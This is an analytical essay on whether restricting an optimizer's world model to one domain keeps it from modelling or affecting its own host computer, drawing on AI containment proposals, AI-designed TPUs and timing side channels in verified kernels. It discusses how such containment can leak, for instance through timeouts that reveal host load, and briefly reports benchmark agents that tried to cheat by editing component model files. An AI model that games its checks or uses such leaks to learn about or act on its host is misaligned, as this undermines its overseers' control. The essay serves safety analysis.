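# Whether restricting a world model's state space excludes the optimizer's own computing substrate

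## What a domain-restricted optimizer is and where its computer comes in

A domain-restricted optimizer is a computer program that searches for good designs in a single subject, such as electronic circuits or drug molecules, using a predictive model that can describe only that subject. Engineers have long used such programs for ordinary design work. A model that contains only voltages and currents cannot represent a person, a bank account or the computer it runs on, and several AI safety proposals rely on such gaps to keep very capable systems harmless.

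A circuit-design program can run for years without any contact with a bank account, but the computer, unlike the other items on that list, carries out every step of the search even when the model leaves it out. It is far from obvious what that omission guarantees.

### An amplifier with 20 unknowns

Suppose an engineer has drawn an amplifier circuit and uses a program to choose 20 component values. For each set of values, a circuit simulator calculates the gain (how much the amplifier enlarges a signal) and the power draw. Each simulation has a limit of 60 seconds of wall-clock (real) time, and any that overruns scores zero.

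The program is an *optimizer*, which means it generates candidates, scores them, and keeps or improves the better ones. A *candidate* is one complete proposal, here a list of 20 numbers. The *world model* is the part of the system that predicts what a candidate would do, here the simulator's equations for transistors, resistors and capacitors. Its *state space* is the set of all situations those equations can describe, so each state assigns voltages and currents to the parts of a circuit. The *evaluator* is the program that starts a simulation and turns the result into a score. All of this runs on the *host*, or *substrate*, which is the physical computer with its operating system. The *host state* is the condition of that computer at a given moment, including its load, free memory, temperature and processor type.

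Wei, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TopoSizing*, sized a real circuit of this kind, an amplifier with seven transistor widths, seven transistor lengths, four ratios and two capacitances to settle. They asked for a gain of at least 100 decibels and a power draw of at most 1 milliwatt, plus five other requirements that the simplified example can do without. Their scoring carries over. Write $F_i(x)$ for the simulated value of metric $i$ on candidate $x$, $C_i$ for its target, and $\varphi_i$ for $+1$ if more is better or $-1$ if less is better. The normalized result is

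$$r_i(x) = \varphi_i \cdot \frac{F_i(x) - C_i}{\max(|F_i(x)|, |C_i|)},$$

which is positive when the candidate beats the target and negative when it falls short. Wei and colleagues add up the shortfalls, so a candidate that meets every target gets 0 and all the others get less. For the amplifier it is handier to put zero at the bottom, where the timeouts go. With two metrics, let

$$S(x) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \min(0, r_i(x)).$$

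A candidate with a gain of 90 decibels and a draw of 1.25 milliwatts misses the gain target by 0.1 and the draw target by 0.2, and scores 0.85. A candidate that meets both targets scores 1.

Nothing in $S$ refers to a computer. A mathematician with enough time could work out $S(x)$ by hand and would always get the same answer. The 60-second limit makes the result depend on how much the computer can do in that time.

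### One cycle of the search

A cycle begins when the search code picks 20 values. Some methods mutate and recombine earlier candidates. Others fit a statistical model that takes little compute to the scores so far, then try a point where that model predicts an improvement. Either way, the host runs the code and keeps past scores in its memory.

The evaluator then writes the circuit as a netlist, a text file that lists each component and its connections, and starts the simulator through the operating system. The operating system divides processor time and memory between the simulator and other running programs. The simulator solves the circuit's equations by repeated approximation, and some candidates need many more rounds than others. If the simulator finishes within 60 seconds on the host's clock, the evaluator computes $S$ from the gain and power. Otherwise, the evaluator stops the simulator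 and records a zero. The search code stores the result and picks another 20 values.

So the host runs the search, runs the simulator and enforces the limit. Write $h$ for the host state and $T(x,h)$ for the time that the simulation of $x$ takes on a host in that state. The score that reaches the search code is

$$\text{score}(x,h) = \begin{cases} S(x) & \text{if } T(x,h) \le 60 \text{ seconds},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

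Suppose the candidate that scored 0.85 takes 50 seconds to simulate on an idle machine. On a busy day the same simulation might take 70 seconds, and the candidate would then score zero, even though the circuit and every variable in the model are the same on both days.

The figures are realistic enough. Wei and colleagues needed 32 samples and 608 seconds on average to meet their amplifier's targets. That is about 19 seconds per sample with everything included, so a 60-second limit would probably cut off only the slow candidates. Their host was also more than one machine. The simulations ran in Spectre, a commercial circuit simulator, while a language model on OpenAI's servers advised the search over the internet.

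Another published example is the search in *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026), which gives a candidate a reward of −1, on a scale whose maximum is 1, if its simulation fails or its output is unreadable. One can't tell from the reward alone whether the circuit or the computer was at fault. The search also simulates each circuit under 17 combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. This temperature is that of the simulated circuit, and the model has no variable for the temperature of the processor running the simulation.

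*PVTSizing 2.0* (2026) compares methods on circuits with 14 to 42 design variables, giving each method ten hours and running up to eight simulations at once. Simulations on the same machine compete for its memory and processor, so one candidate's running time can depend on which others are running at the same time.

Time limits also affect which methods look good. *AgenticSizing* (Hao, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of sizing circuits on a workstation with a 48-core processor. Because the methods work so differently, it used wall-clock time as the main basis of comparison and counted a run as a failure if it had not met every target when time ran out. On a two-stage amplifier with 29 variables, three conventional methods failed all five of their attempts within the two hours allowed. This is a fair test of what an engineer can get done in an afternoon, but the result depends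 on the workstation as well as the methods, since a faster machine would have run more simulations in the same two hours.

Molecular design follows the same pattern. A candidate might be a small protein, written as a sequence of amino acids. The world model predicts how the protein folds and whether it sticks to a target, and the state space holds the positions of atoms. If a long sequence exhausts the host's memory, the evaluator records a failure that no arrangement of atoms explains. Here, though, a laboratory can take over the last part of the evaluation, which then no longer runs on the same processor as the search. The host can still affect the outcome, because programs running on it select which candidates to make.

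### Why anyone would count on the omission

According to the argument behind this hope, a planning system chooses its actions by the consequences its model predicts. To plan to acquire more computers, deceive the engineer who reads its results or tamper with its own score, it would need a model that includes computers, engineers or scoring programs. If the model left these out, the system could not form those plans, however powerful its search was. Safety would then not depend on giving the system the right values, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

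Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, worked out an early version of this. Drexler assumed that AI systems can already improve AI systems, that their inner workings are opaque, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them, and that no full solution to controlling them is ready. The plan starts by using such a system to build the smallest program that can still learn as well as the original. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length.) Facts about the world take up room, and a learner doesn't need to know Chinese vocabulary to be able to learn Chinese, so the smallest learner should contain almost no such facts. Engineers then teach copies of it one specialty each, controlling what information goes in, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They restart a copy from the same saved state before every task so that it doesn't accumulate whatever the tasks reveal.

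Drexler's appendix applies the scheme to engineering, in a loop that differs from the amplifier loop only in its ambition. Design generators propose candidates, design evaluators score them, a simulation server models the physics, and a catalogue stores the designs worth keeping.

Drexler acknowledged that tasks in some fields carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and that it can be very hard to judge how much a specialist could infer from them. He also acknowledged that safe specialists can form an unsafe whole, and that means-ends analysis, or working out steps towards a goal, forms a continuum that includes "both circuit design and strategic planning". Restarting between tasks has a limit too. Within a task, the amplifier search has to remember its earlier scores to do better than guessing, and the host computer can affect the search through those scores. One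 of Drexler's examples of a useful specialist is a computer architect, whose metered knowledge would have to include how computers work.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 "STEM AI" proposal has a similar aim but adds a check on the model's internals. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for finding out what a neural network represents) to ensure that its reasoning stays inside that sandbox. Hubinger saw the main benefit as safety from deception, since a system with no model of humans would be much worse at tricking them. But Hubinger did not think the sandbox was enough, because a model whose reasoning stays inside it could still create another model whose reasoning does not. In the limit, the best-performing STEM AI would probably have goals that conflict with people's. The system would also have limited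 uses. It might solve protein folding, but it could not help with research on aligning AI to human wishes, because its safety comes from having no model of humans.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the fullest case for leaving humans out of the world model. Their main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. If the system has a good model of human approval, a plan that looks excellent may be excellent, or it may merely suit the people who check it. Without such a model, a plan's looking good is better evidence that it is good, because the audit is more independent of what it audits. They also argue that programming mistakes, such as flipping the sign of the objective, are likely to have worse results in a system that has detailed information about what people care about.

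Both arguments are about humans, not hardware. A transit planner with a detailed model of its own processor but no model of people would pass Kumar and Garrabrant's test. Another system might model its users in detail but not its processor. Both would count as "domain-restricted", but an argument for leaving people out of the model does not automatically support leaving out the hardware.

One of their observations does carry over to the host. They point out that leaving out human models does not fully solve the audit problem, because developers who find a flawed design will reject it, adjust the system and try again. Over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the audit misses, even if no part of any version represents the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that does model people. That seems right when the rounds are few and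 slow, but it may not hold for an amplifier search, which may go through thousands of rounds in a night.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat narrow knowledge as one precaution among several. They attribute an agent's danger to the combination of the actions open to it, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence, which includes its knowledge. They claim that removing any one of these would address most of the ways people could lose control. They are more guarded about narrow agents, saying that the risks "cannot be entirely eliminated", though they may become small enough to accept, and that several narrow systems might collude.

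Bengio and colleagues mention two ways to make a system narrow: training it on a limited dataset and distilling a small model from a general one. These restrictions are looser than the amplifier's. A simulator built from circuit equations has no way to represent facts about processors, but a neural network trained on circuit data has many adjustable numbers with no fixed meaning, and what they come to represent depends on the data. Stricter ideas include epistemic exclusion, which would bar an AI from ever modelling some chosen part of the world, and the self-unaware oracle, a question-answering system with no concept of itself.

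### Restriction as a choice

For a long time, the programs that were good at design were narrow, so the question of whether to restrict the model hardly arose. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed general-purpose models designing new protein shapes and sequences with only reasoning and code. An internal model matched or beat specialized models on many of the tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. Specialized models still helped in that experiment by proposing sequences for the shapes and choosing which candidates to test.

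Hao and colleagues also used a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.2, for circuit design, because nobody had built one specifically for analog circuits. It succeeded in four out of five attempts on the two-stage amplifier on which the three conventional methods had failed, using between 11 and 29 simulations each time. It could only change designated component values within set bounds, so its actions were about as limited as the amplifier search's list of 20 numbers. But it had learned from a vast range of text, much of it about computers. Restricting what a system can output does not by itself restrict what its model can describe.

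A wider output channel gives an optimizer more ways to use general knowledge. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a set of circuit-design tasks for AI agents, the agents edit files and run simulations until they stop or an undisclosed time limit expires. Reviewers found that agents had tried to cheat, including by trying to change the temperature coefficients in the files that describe how the manufacturer's components behave. In response, the benchmark's developers graded the work in a separate, isolated environment that receives only the submitted circuit. An optimizer that outputs only lists of component values cannot cheat in this way.

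Developers who choose a restricted model give up flexibility. Specialized protein models accept only certain kinds of input, as OpenAI notes. Adding a new kind requires changing the software or training the model further, while a general model needs only a new prompt. Developers who accept this limitation for the sake of safety should know how much safety it provides.

### Three questions inside the word "excludes"

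Someone who says that the amplifier's state space excludes the host could be making any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

Whether a model can represent the host computer depends on the model's state space. The amplifier model apparently can't, because no assignment of its voltages and currents stands for a busy processor.

*Does the host affect the optimizer's observations and scores?* Answering this requires looking at the whole loop, including the parts people don't usually think of as the model. The amplifier's scores depend on $h$ through the 60-second limit, and would even if the simulator's equations were perfect.

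The optimizer could choose candidates for their effects on the host in two ways. First, it could plan in the model, choosing candidates by the consequences that the world model predicts. The arguments for leaving variables out of the model concern this kind of planning, and a missing variable does block it. Second, it could select on real runs, choosing candidates by what happened when the host executed them, whether or not any model predicted it. If circuits that put less load on the host's memory finish in time more often, the search will keep more of them, even if the model has no variable for memory.

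## Whether a model can leave out the machine it runs on

Anyone who expects the amplifier search to leave its own computer alone because the model omits it is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Every state that the model can describe assigns values to domain variables, which for the amplifier are voltages and currents.
2. No domain variable stands for the host.
3. The optimizer ranks candidates only by the domain states that the model predicts for them.

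It follows that the optimizer never chooses a candidate for its effect on the host.

Simulating any candidate affects the host by warming the processor and filling some memory, but an optimizer chooses a candidate *for* such an effect only if the effect changes the ranking. Here $M(x)$ is the state that the model predicts for candidate $x$, $u$ is the rule that turns a predicted state into a score, and $e(x)$ is what simulating $x$ does to the host. The ranking depends on $u(M(x))$ alone (premise 3), and $M(x)$ contains neither $e(x)$ nor any stand-in for it (premises 1 and 2), so changing $e(x)$ leaves $u(M(x))$ the same. If the model predicts 90 decibels and 1.25 milliwatts for each of two amplifiers, both score 0.85, even if one takes 5 seconds to simulate and the other takes 50.

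The argument is valid, and it holds however powerful the search is, because even a search that tried every possible candidate would still compare the same values of $u(M(x))$. The search can still affect the host by accident. If high-gain amplifiers happen to be slow to simulate, a search for gain will keep the host busy, but it would have picked the same amplifiers if they had been quick to simulate.

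Premise 3 fails when scores come from real runs. For example, *VPR-Evolve* (2026) rewrites the source code of a chip-layout tool and includes the tool's running time in the score. But the first two premises also have problems, even for an optimizer that plans only in its model.

### A simulator that can describe a processor

Premise 2 is less safe than it sounds. An amplifier isn't a computer, but the simulator's equations apply to transistors, resistors and capacitors in any arrangement, including a processor. If an engineer entered the netlist for the type of processor the simulator runs on, the result would be a valid state, with a voltage for every wire.

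Nobody could simulate a whole modern processor this way, because it has billions of transistors. Engineers do simulate small blocks, such as an adder or a memory cell. The simulator could be working out the voltages in an adder while the host's own copies of that adder do the arithmetic. The same equations could describe the rest of the chip, but solving them would take too much time and memory.

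The amplifier search can't arrive at this by accident, since it only changes 20 values in a circuit the engineer has already drawn, and none of its candidates is a processor. That protection comes from the engineer's netlist, and confining the model to electronics would not have provided it. Molecular design is safer in this respect, because a model that represents only chains of amino acids can't represent transistors.

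### Optimizers that design processors

Google has used optimizers to lay out its own processors since 2020. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method for placing a chip's large components, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2021. The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that AlphaChip starts from a blank grid, places one component at a time, and gets a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. A neural network learns how connected components relate to each other, so practice on one chip helps with the next.

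According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), Google sent 10 of AlphaChip's layouts to manufacture in 2020 as part of the v5e, a version of its own AI processor, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Another 15 followed in the TPU v5p in 2021, and 25 in the Trillium chip in 2022. Seven more went into Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. AlphaChip also contributed to Ironwood, the TPU that Google opened to cloud customers in November 2025, according to *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* (Marini, 2025). *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (ServeTheHome, 2025) adds that Google's engineers used AI on Ironwood's arithmetic circuits as well as its floor plan.

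Researchers dispute how good the layouts are. A team led by Cheng reported in 2023 that it could not match the published results. Goldie and colleagues, who developed the method, reply that Cheng's team skipped the practice stage and used 26 processes to collect experience instead of the original 512. They also report that *Nature* investigated and upheld the work. Later researchers credit AlphaChip for the idea but are less positive about its execution: *DiversePlace* (2026) groups it with early methods that were slow and often scaled poorly, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes how much trial and error it needs. This dispute matters little to the question of what a model can describe, because even a mediocre layout is a layout of a processor.

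In the *Nature* work, AlphaChip's training ran on 16 graphics processors, not on the chips it was laying out. But Google could move the training to TPUs. AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier TPU generations, such as memory controllers and data buffers, so its practice material could then include the layout of the machine it runs on. The model, including its grid, components and rewards, would stay the same.

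AlphaChip's reward comes from estimates of wire length, crowding and congestion, so its model covers where the parts of a processor sit and how they connect, but has no variable for a calculation in progress. A model can therefore describe a processor in great detail and still leave out features of a host that matter to the amplifier search, such as how busy the host is.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the machine it runs on. In this system, Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Novikov and colleagues used it to try to reduce the area and power draw of an arithmetic circuit without changing the circuit's function. The circuit came from the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices and was written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Engineers had already optimized it heavily, but AlphaEvolve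 found some unnecessary bits to remove. TPU designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. The success was modest, since software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the AlphaEvolve system was a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and that one counterintuitive circuit it designed went into the silicon. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

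Dean's phrase leaves out the manufacturing step. Google trains Gemini on TPUs and very probably runs AlphaEvolve's models on them too, but an edit to a circuit design affects only chips that have not been made yet. Removing those bits did not change the chips AlphaEvolve was running on at the time. A later version of AlphaEvolve might well run on the improved chip, but only because people at Google manufactured it and put it in a data centre.

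Whether AlphaEvolve chose the edit for its effect on the host depends on what "the host" means, and Premise 2 leaves this ambiguous. If it means the particular machine that ran the search, AlphaEvolve did not, because the edit had no effect on that machine. If it means whatever machine runs AlphaEvolve in future, the answer is less clear, because the evaluator favoured the edit for the power it would save in a kind of chip, and some future host may be a chip of that kind.

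AlphaEvolve is not a domain-restricted optimizer. It uses general-purpose language models, which probably encode the fact that Gemini runs on TPUs. AlphaChip and the circuit simulator have no such general knowledge, so they test the premise more fairly.

### "This one is mine"

A simulator that holds the full netlist of its own processor still lacks the information that it is running on that processor. Two philosophers explained in 1979 why adding more description does not supply this information.

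In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap, and eventually he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was true and about him. But he did nothing about his own sack until he came to believe "I am making a mess".

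"I" is an *indexical*, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, and when and where. Perry argues that some indexicals are essential, meaning that an explanation of what someone does fails if a name or a description replaces them. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, a belief he would express using "I". Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could agree that every sentence in it is true and still disagree about where they are.

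Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so learning a proposition narrows down which world one lives in. But being in a particular place is a property that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack, so no set of worlds corresponds to it. Lewis's example is a world with two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. Each knows every true proposition about that world, but neither knows which god he is. The missing knowledge can't be another proposition, because they already know every true one. Lewis calls it knowledge *de se*, or about oneself, and analyses it as ascribing a property to oneself.

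A more ordinary example is two identical servers in a rack, each running the same simulator on the netlist of their common processor design. Every equation and voltage is the same in both models. They still match exactly if both are given a complete inventory of the building, with serial numbers and shelf positions, so neither model can contain the information about which of the two servers it runs on. Premise 2 therefore survives if it means that no variable *identifies* the host, but it is false for circuit simulators if it means that no variable can *describe* the host.

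Lewis also explains how someone might get out of this predicament, using Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is. But if he also looks around, and reads that exactly one person is in a position to see what he sees, and that this person is Lingens, in aisle five on floor six, he can work out both. For an optimizer, the counterpart of looking around would be receiving any input that depends on the host, such as a serial number from the operating system or a pattern of timeouts. A capable enough learner might infer its own hardware from such input.

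How much safety comes from an optimizer not knowing that a particular machine is its own is a separate question. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), a reply to Perry, argues that acting on a thing does not in general require taking account of how a word like "I" or "this" relates to it. Perry still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant.

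Simple machines seem to support the reply. A thermostat heats the room it hangs in without any record of which room that is, because it is wired to that room's heater. Likewise, a command to free memory acts on whichever computer executes it. If a planner's outputs run on its host, and its model covers what such commands do to the machine that executes them, the planner could change its host without identifying it.

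So premise 2 must rule out variables that pick out the host by its role, such as "the machine that simulates this candidate", as well as those that use "mine". That description contains no indexical and fits whichever machine runs the simulation. A model with a variable for that machine's load could predict which candidates would overrun their 60-second limit.

The circuit simulator has no such variable, even if it also simulates a processor. An engineer could put the amplifier's netlist and the processor's netlist into the same simulation, but no equation would connect the amplifier's component values to the processor's workload. To connect them, the engineer would have to load the simulated processor's memory with a copy of the simulator and the amplifier's netlist, simulating a computer that is simulating an amplifier. The equations allow this, but it would take an absurd amount of computation.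 Even then, the scoring rule would use only the amplifier's gain and power draw. Premise 2 therefore holds for the amplifier search because nobody has built the connection, and anyone can confirm this by reading the netlist and the scoring rule.

### Variables that nobody named

Reading the netlist works as a check because a person wrote the model and every variable in it has a fixed meaning. For example, the same variable represents the voltage at node 7 in every simulation. Premise 1, that every state assigns values to domain variables, presupposes such fixed meanings.

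Learned models are different. Suppose the engineer gets tired of waiting for the simulator and trains a neural network to predict its results. The network turns the 20 component values $x$ into a list of hidden numbers $z$, and then turns those into a prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g(z).$$

Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ until $\hat{y}$ is close to the recorded results, but it puts no condition on what any of the hidden numbers stands for. Accurate prediction can't determine what they stand for, even in principle. If we replace $z$ with $Az$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and have the second stage undo the change before it does anything else, the predictions stay the same even though every hidden number may be different.

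The inputs to such a network are domain variables, and its outputs may be too. The numbers in between are whatever helped reduce the error. AlphaChip's network uses these hidden numbers to represent the relations between components, and its developers never had to write down what each one means.

A model that learns its hidden numbers from data can end up representing the host machine. Suppose the engineer trains the network on the scores from 10,000 past runs, including the zeros for simulations that timed out. To predict those scores well, the network has to predict the zeros, and no property of the amplifier as a circuit explains them. Some of the hidden numbers may therefore come to track how long a candidate takes to simulate on the engineer's machine. A list of the network's inputs would not reveal this, because nobody gave it a variable for the host.

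Because $z$ depends only on $x$, this network can only learn regularities that held across the training runs, such as which circuits were usually too slow, and cannot track the machine's current load. This limit weakens if the engineer also feeds in the most recent scores.

### The basement and the number 333

One response is to bar the model from learning about the host, which would be a form of epistemic exclusion. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, also allowed a milder version, in which the AI models the excluded part only in a restricted, less accurate way. Ideally the exclusion would also be reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to change itself would leave it in place. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build such an exclusion.

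Leaving one thing out of a model is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky asks how to make an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. Suppose the basement contains a freezer. It adds to the electricity bill, makes a hum that visitors hear through the floor, and affects how much meat you buy at once. An AI that has to predict all of these will do better if some internal quantity tracks the freezer. Yudkowsky suspects that many naive designs would end up with something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role.

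In his other example, he asks whether there could be a really good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 is prime. A number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to 9, as those of 333 do, so the mathematician would have to avoid applying this familiar rule to 333. It would also have to be careful when asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer is 333 and 3 is therefore a factor. Keeping one small fact out means interfering with general methods that are useful everywhere else.

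The hidden numbers that track slow simulations are a stand-in for the host, like the one in the basement example. They appear because the host affects the scores that the network has to predict. The hand-written simulator isn't pushed toward such a stand-in, because its equations aren't fitted to records. The host is therefore harder to exclude when it influences more of the data to be predicted. An AI that had to forecast everything in a data centre except the behaviour of its own server would face nearly the same problem as in the basement example. For the network that predicts amplifiers, most of the host's influence comes through the zeros.

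Yudkowsky concedes that practice may be more forgiving than the examples suggest. An exclusion usually has a practical purpose, and some level of exclusion would be enough to serve it. That might not require a model to be completely ignorant of the excluded thing while making the best possible predictions about everything else. The engineer could easily train the network only on simulations that finished and have it predict gain and power instead of the final score. The network would then be useless for warning about timeouts, and it might be less accurate for slow circuits because fewer of them would be in the data, but many engineers would accept those limitations.

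A good enough exclusion is harder to define for the host machine than for a basement that someone only wants to keep private. If even a very rough representation of the machine can affect which candidates an optimizer prefers, the exclusion has to keep out rough representations too.

### Too small to hold the whole machine

A model's size doesn't settle whether it leaves out the computer it runs on. The argument from size is that the model is only part of what the computer stores, so it can't contain the computer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, presents the general version of this argument. To model its whole environment in every detail, such an agent would have to model itself in every detail. That self-model would be as big as the agent, so it wouldn't fit inside the agent.

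A model that occupies only part of a computer's memory has too few states to distinguish every state of that memory. Suppose the computer has 64 gigabytes of memory and the model takes up one of them. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the model can be in at most $2^{8 \times 10^9}$ states, while the whole memory can be in $2^{512 \times 10^9}$. On average, each state of the model therefore has to cover at least $2^{504 \times 10^9}$ states of the memory, and the model can't tell these apart, however well it is designed.

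This is a limit on tracking the machine's exact condition from moment to moment. A description of the machine's design can be far smaller than the machine, because a chip repeats the same few structures, and a netlist can define a memory cell once and then call for billions of copies. *Embedded Agency* similarly allows that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. In the online discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, an illustrated version of the same material, one reader doubted that an embedded agent can't hold an exact model of its environment. The doubt seems fair if a compact set of rules counts as a model, but this doesn't help with prediction, because if a computer simulates itself step by step while also doing its other work, the simulation will fall behind the computer.

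Another reader in that discussion cited Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The reader took it to mean that an agent will act suboptimally if its model doesn't fully match the world. That may be true of an agent that has to get everything right, but an optimizer that is only trying to finish its simulations on time can ignore nearly everything about the machine it runs on.

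People also plan around tables and chairs without tracking atoms, and *Embedded Agency* describes the need for such high-level models as another consequence of being smaller than the world. A high-level model of the amplifier's host could be tiny. The busy day slows the 50-second candidate by a factor of 1.4, and any factor above 1.2 pushes it past the limit. One number, the current slowdown, is therefore enough to predict whether the candidate will score 0.85 or zero, without the exact contents of the other 63 gigabytes.

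An engineer could search the simulator's equations for such a number and confirm that it isn't there. In a trained network, the number might be spread across thousands of hidden values that also serve other purposes. *Embedded Agency* says that world models should be made of understandable parts. Anyone relying on premise 1 needs this in practice, because otherwise they have no list of variables to check.

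## How timeouts and crashes carry information about the machine

Even a complete list of the model's variables covers only what the model can describe. The evaluator determines whether the host machine affects the scores, and an engineer can test for this effect without inspecting the model.

### The independence condition

Write $E(x,h)$ for whatever the evaluator returns when it runs candidate $x$ on a host in state $h$. The host has no effect on the task if, for every candidate $x$ and any two host states $h$ and $h'$,

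$$E(x,h) = E(x,h').$$

The amplifier's formula $S(x)$ meets this condition, but the score with the 60-second limit does not, because the same candidate can finish on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. The condition allows the host to vary in ways that don't affect the result, such as fan speed. If $h$ is only a rough label like "idle" or "busy", results may vary by chance under each label, and the condition then requires every result to have the same probability under both.

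Computer security has a close relative of this condition. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. They describe a computer as a machine whose state changes with each user's commands, with an output function that gives what each user sees in each state. To test whether a group $G$ interferes with a user $u$, take any sequence of commands $w$, delete the ones that came from $G$, and run the rest. The group is noninterfering if, for every possible sequence,

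$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u,$$

where the left side is what $u$ sees after the full sequence and $p_G(w)$ is the sequence without $G$'s commands. One of their examples concerns the commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If those commands don't interfere with $u$, and the file didn't exist at the start, then $u$ will always find that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

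For the amplifier, let $G$ be all the other programs on the host and let $u$ be the search code. Deleting $G$'s commands is equivalent to running the search alone on the host, so noninterference means that the search gets the same scores alongside other programs as it would alone. The independence condition can be stricter, because hosts also differ in ways that no program's commands cause, such as processor type or room temperature.

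Both definitions need a full account of what the receiver sees. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers everything the system gives its users, and they set aside whatever users learn by other routes. In the amplifier search, the receiver sees the order in which scores arrive as well as the scores themselves, and the host can affect that order. Suppose the evaluator runs eight simulations at once, the maximum in *PVTSizing 2.0*, and the search code picks a new candidate whenever one of them finishes. Even with no time limit, so that every score equals $S(x)$, the load on the machine could change which simulation finishes first, and therefore which scores the search code has when it picks the next candidate. If the whole run has a two-hour deadline, a busy machine also gets through fewer candidates. So $E$ has to include the order and number of results as well as their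 values.

### Proofs of isolation that leave out time

Even extremely careful people can easily leave time out of such an account. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, gave a machine-checked proof that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce a version of noninterference between partitions, which are groups of programs that the system keeps apart. The proof took about 51 person-months, on top of 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel matches its specification. In the threat model, every program is malicious, knows the code of the whole system, and works with the others to break the policy. If the hardware and compiler are correct and the configuration is suitable, no partition can learn another's secrets through memory, processor registers or the kernel's own data.

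The proof doesn't cover fine-grained timing, because the formal model of the machine has no variable for it. Murray and colleagues list the channels that remain. Partitions that share a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) can slow each other down by pushing out each other's data. A partition can also delay the start of the next one by calling the kernel just before its time slice ends, because the kernel ignores interrupts while it handles the call.

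An engineer could therefore run the amplifier search in its own partition, meet every assumption of the proof, and still find that a candidate very close to the 60-second limit passes or fails depending on what another partition is doing. The proof is still correct, but its model has no variable for fine-grained time, so it can't support conclusions about it, just as the circuit simulator's equations can't support conclusions about the host.

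In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) describe the mechanisms an operating system needs to stop the activities of one security domain from affecting the execution speed of another. When two domains take turns on a processor core, the system has to clear the core's caches at every switch. Clearing takes longer when there is more changed data to write back to memory, so the system must also wait until the worst-case time has passed. Otherwise, the length of the switch would reveal information. Larger caches have to be divided between the domains, and each domain needs its own copy of most of the kernel. Ge and colleagues built these mechanisms into seL4 and found them effective within the limits of the hardware. One such limit was that mainstream processors had no way to divide the capacity of the connections between cores and memory.

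A proof is still some way off. In the September 2026 talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that the team had changed its approach after the original one caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, not counting those already repaired. Work on the abstract model was in progress, and the C code was still to come. Sison also reported that communicating between domains without a timing leak, by copying data between separate memories, adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, says on its project page, *Time Protection*, that complete protection is impossible on present hardware.

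In a footnote, Ge and colleagues mention a much simpler remedy, denying the attacker access to real time, but dismiss it as infeasible except in extremely constrained settings. An amplifier search is such a setting, because it needs scores but not a clock. The 60-second limit still gives it a crude clock by revealing whether a run finished in time.

### How much one timeout reveals

Suppose a borderline design takes about a minute to simulate, with some variation between runs. It times out with probability 0.1 when the host is idle and 0.9 when the host is busy, and the two conditions are equally likely.

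Before the evaluation, someone who wants to know whether the host is busy faces a fair coin, which is one bit of uncertainty. After a timeout, the probability that the host is busy is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

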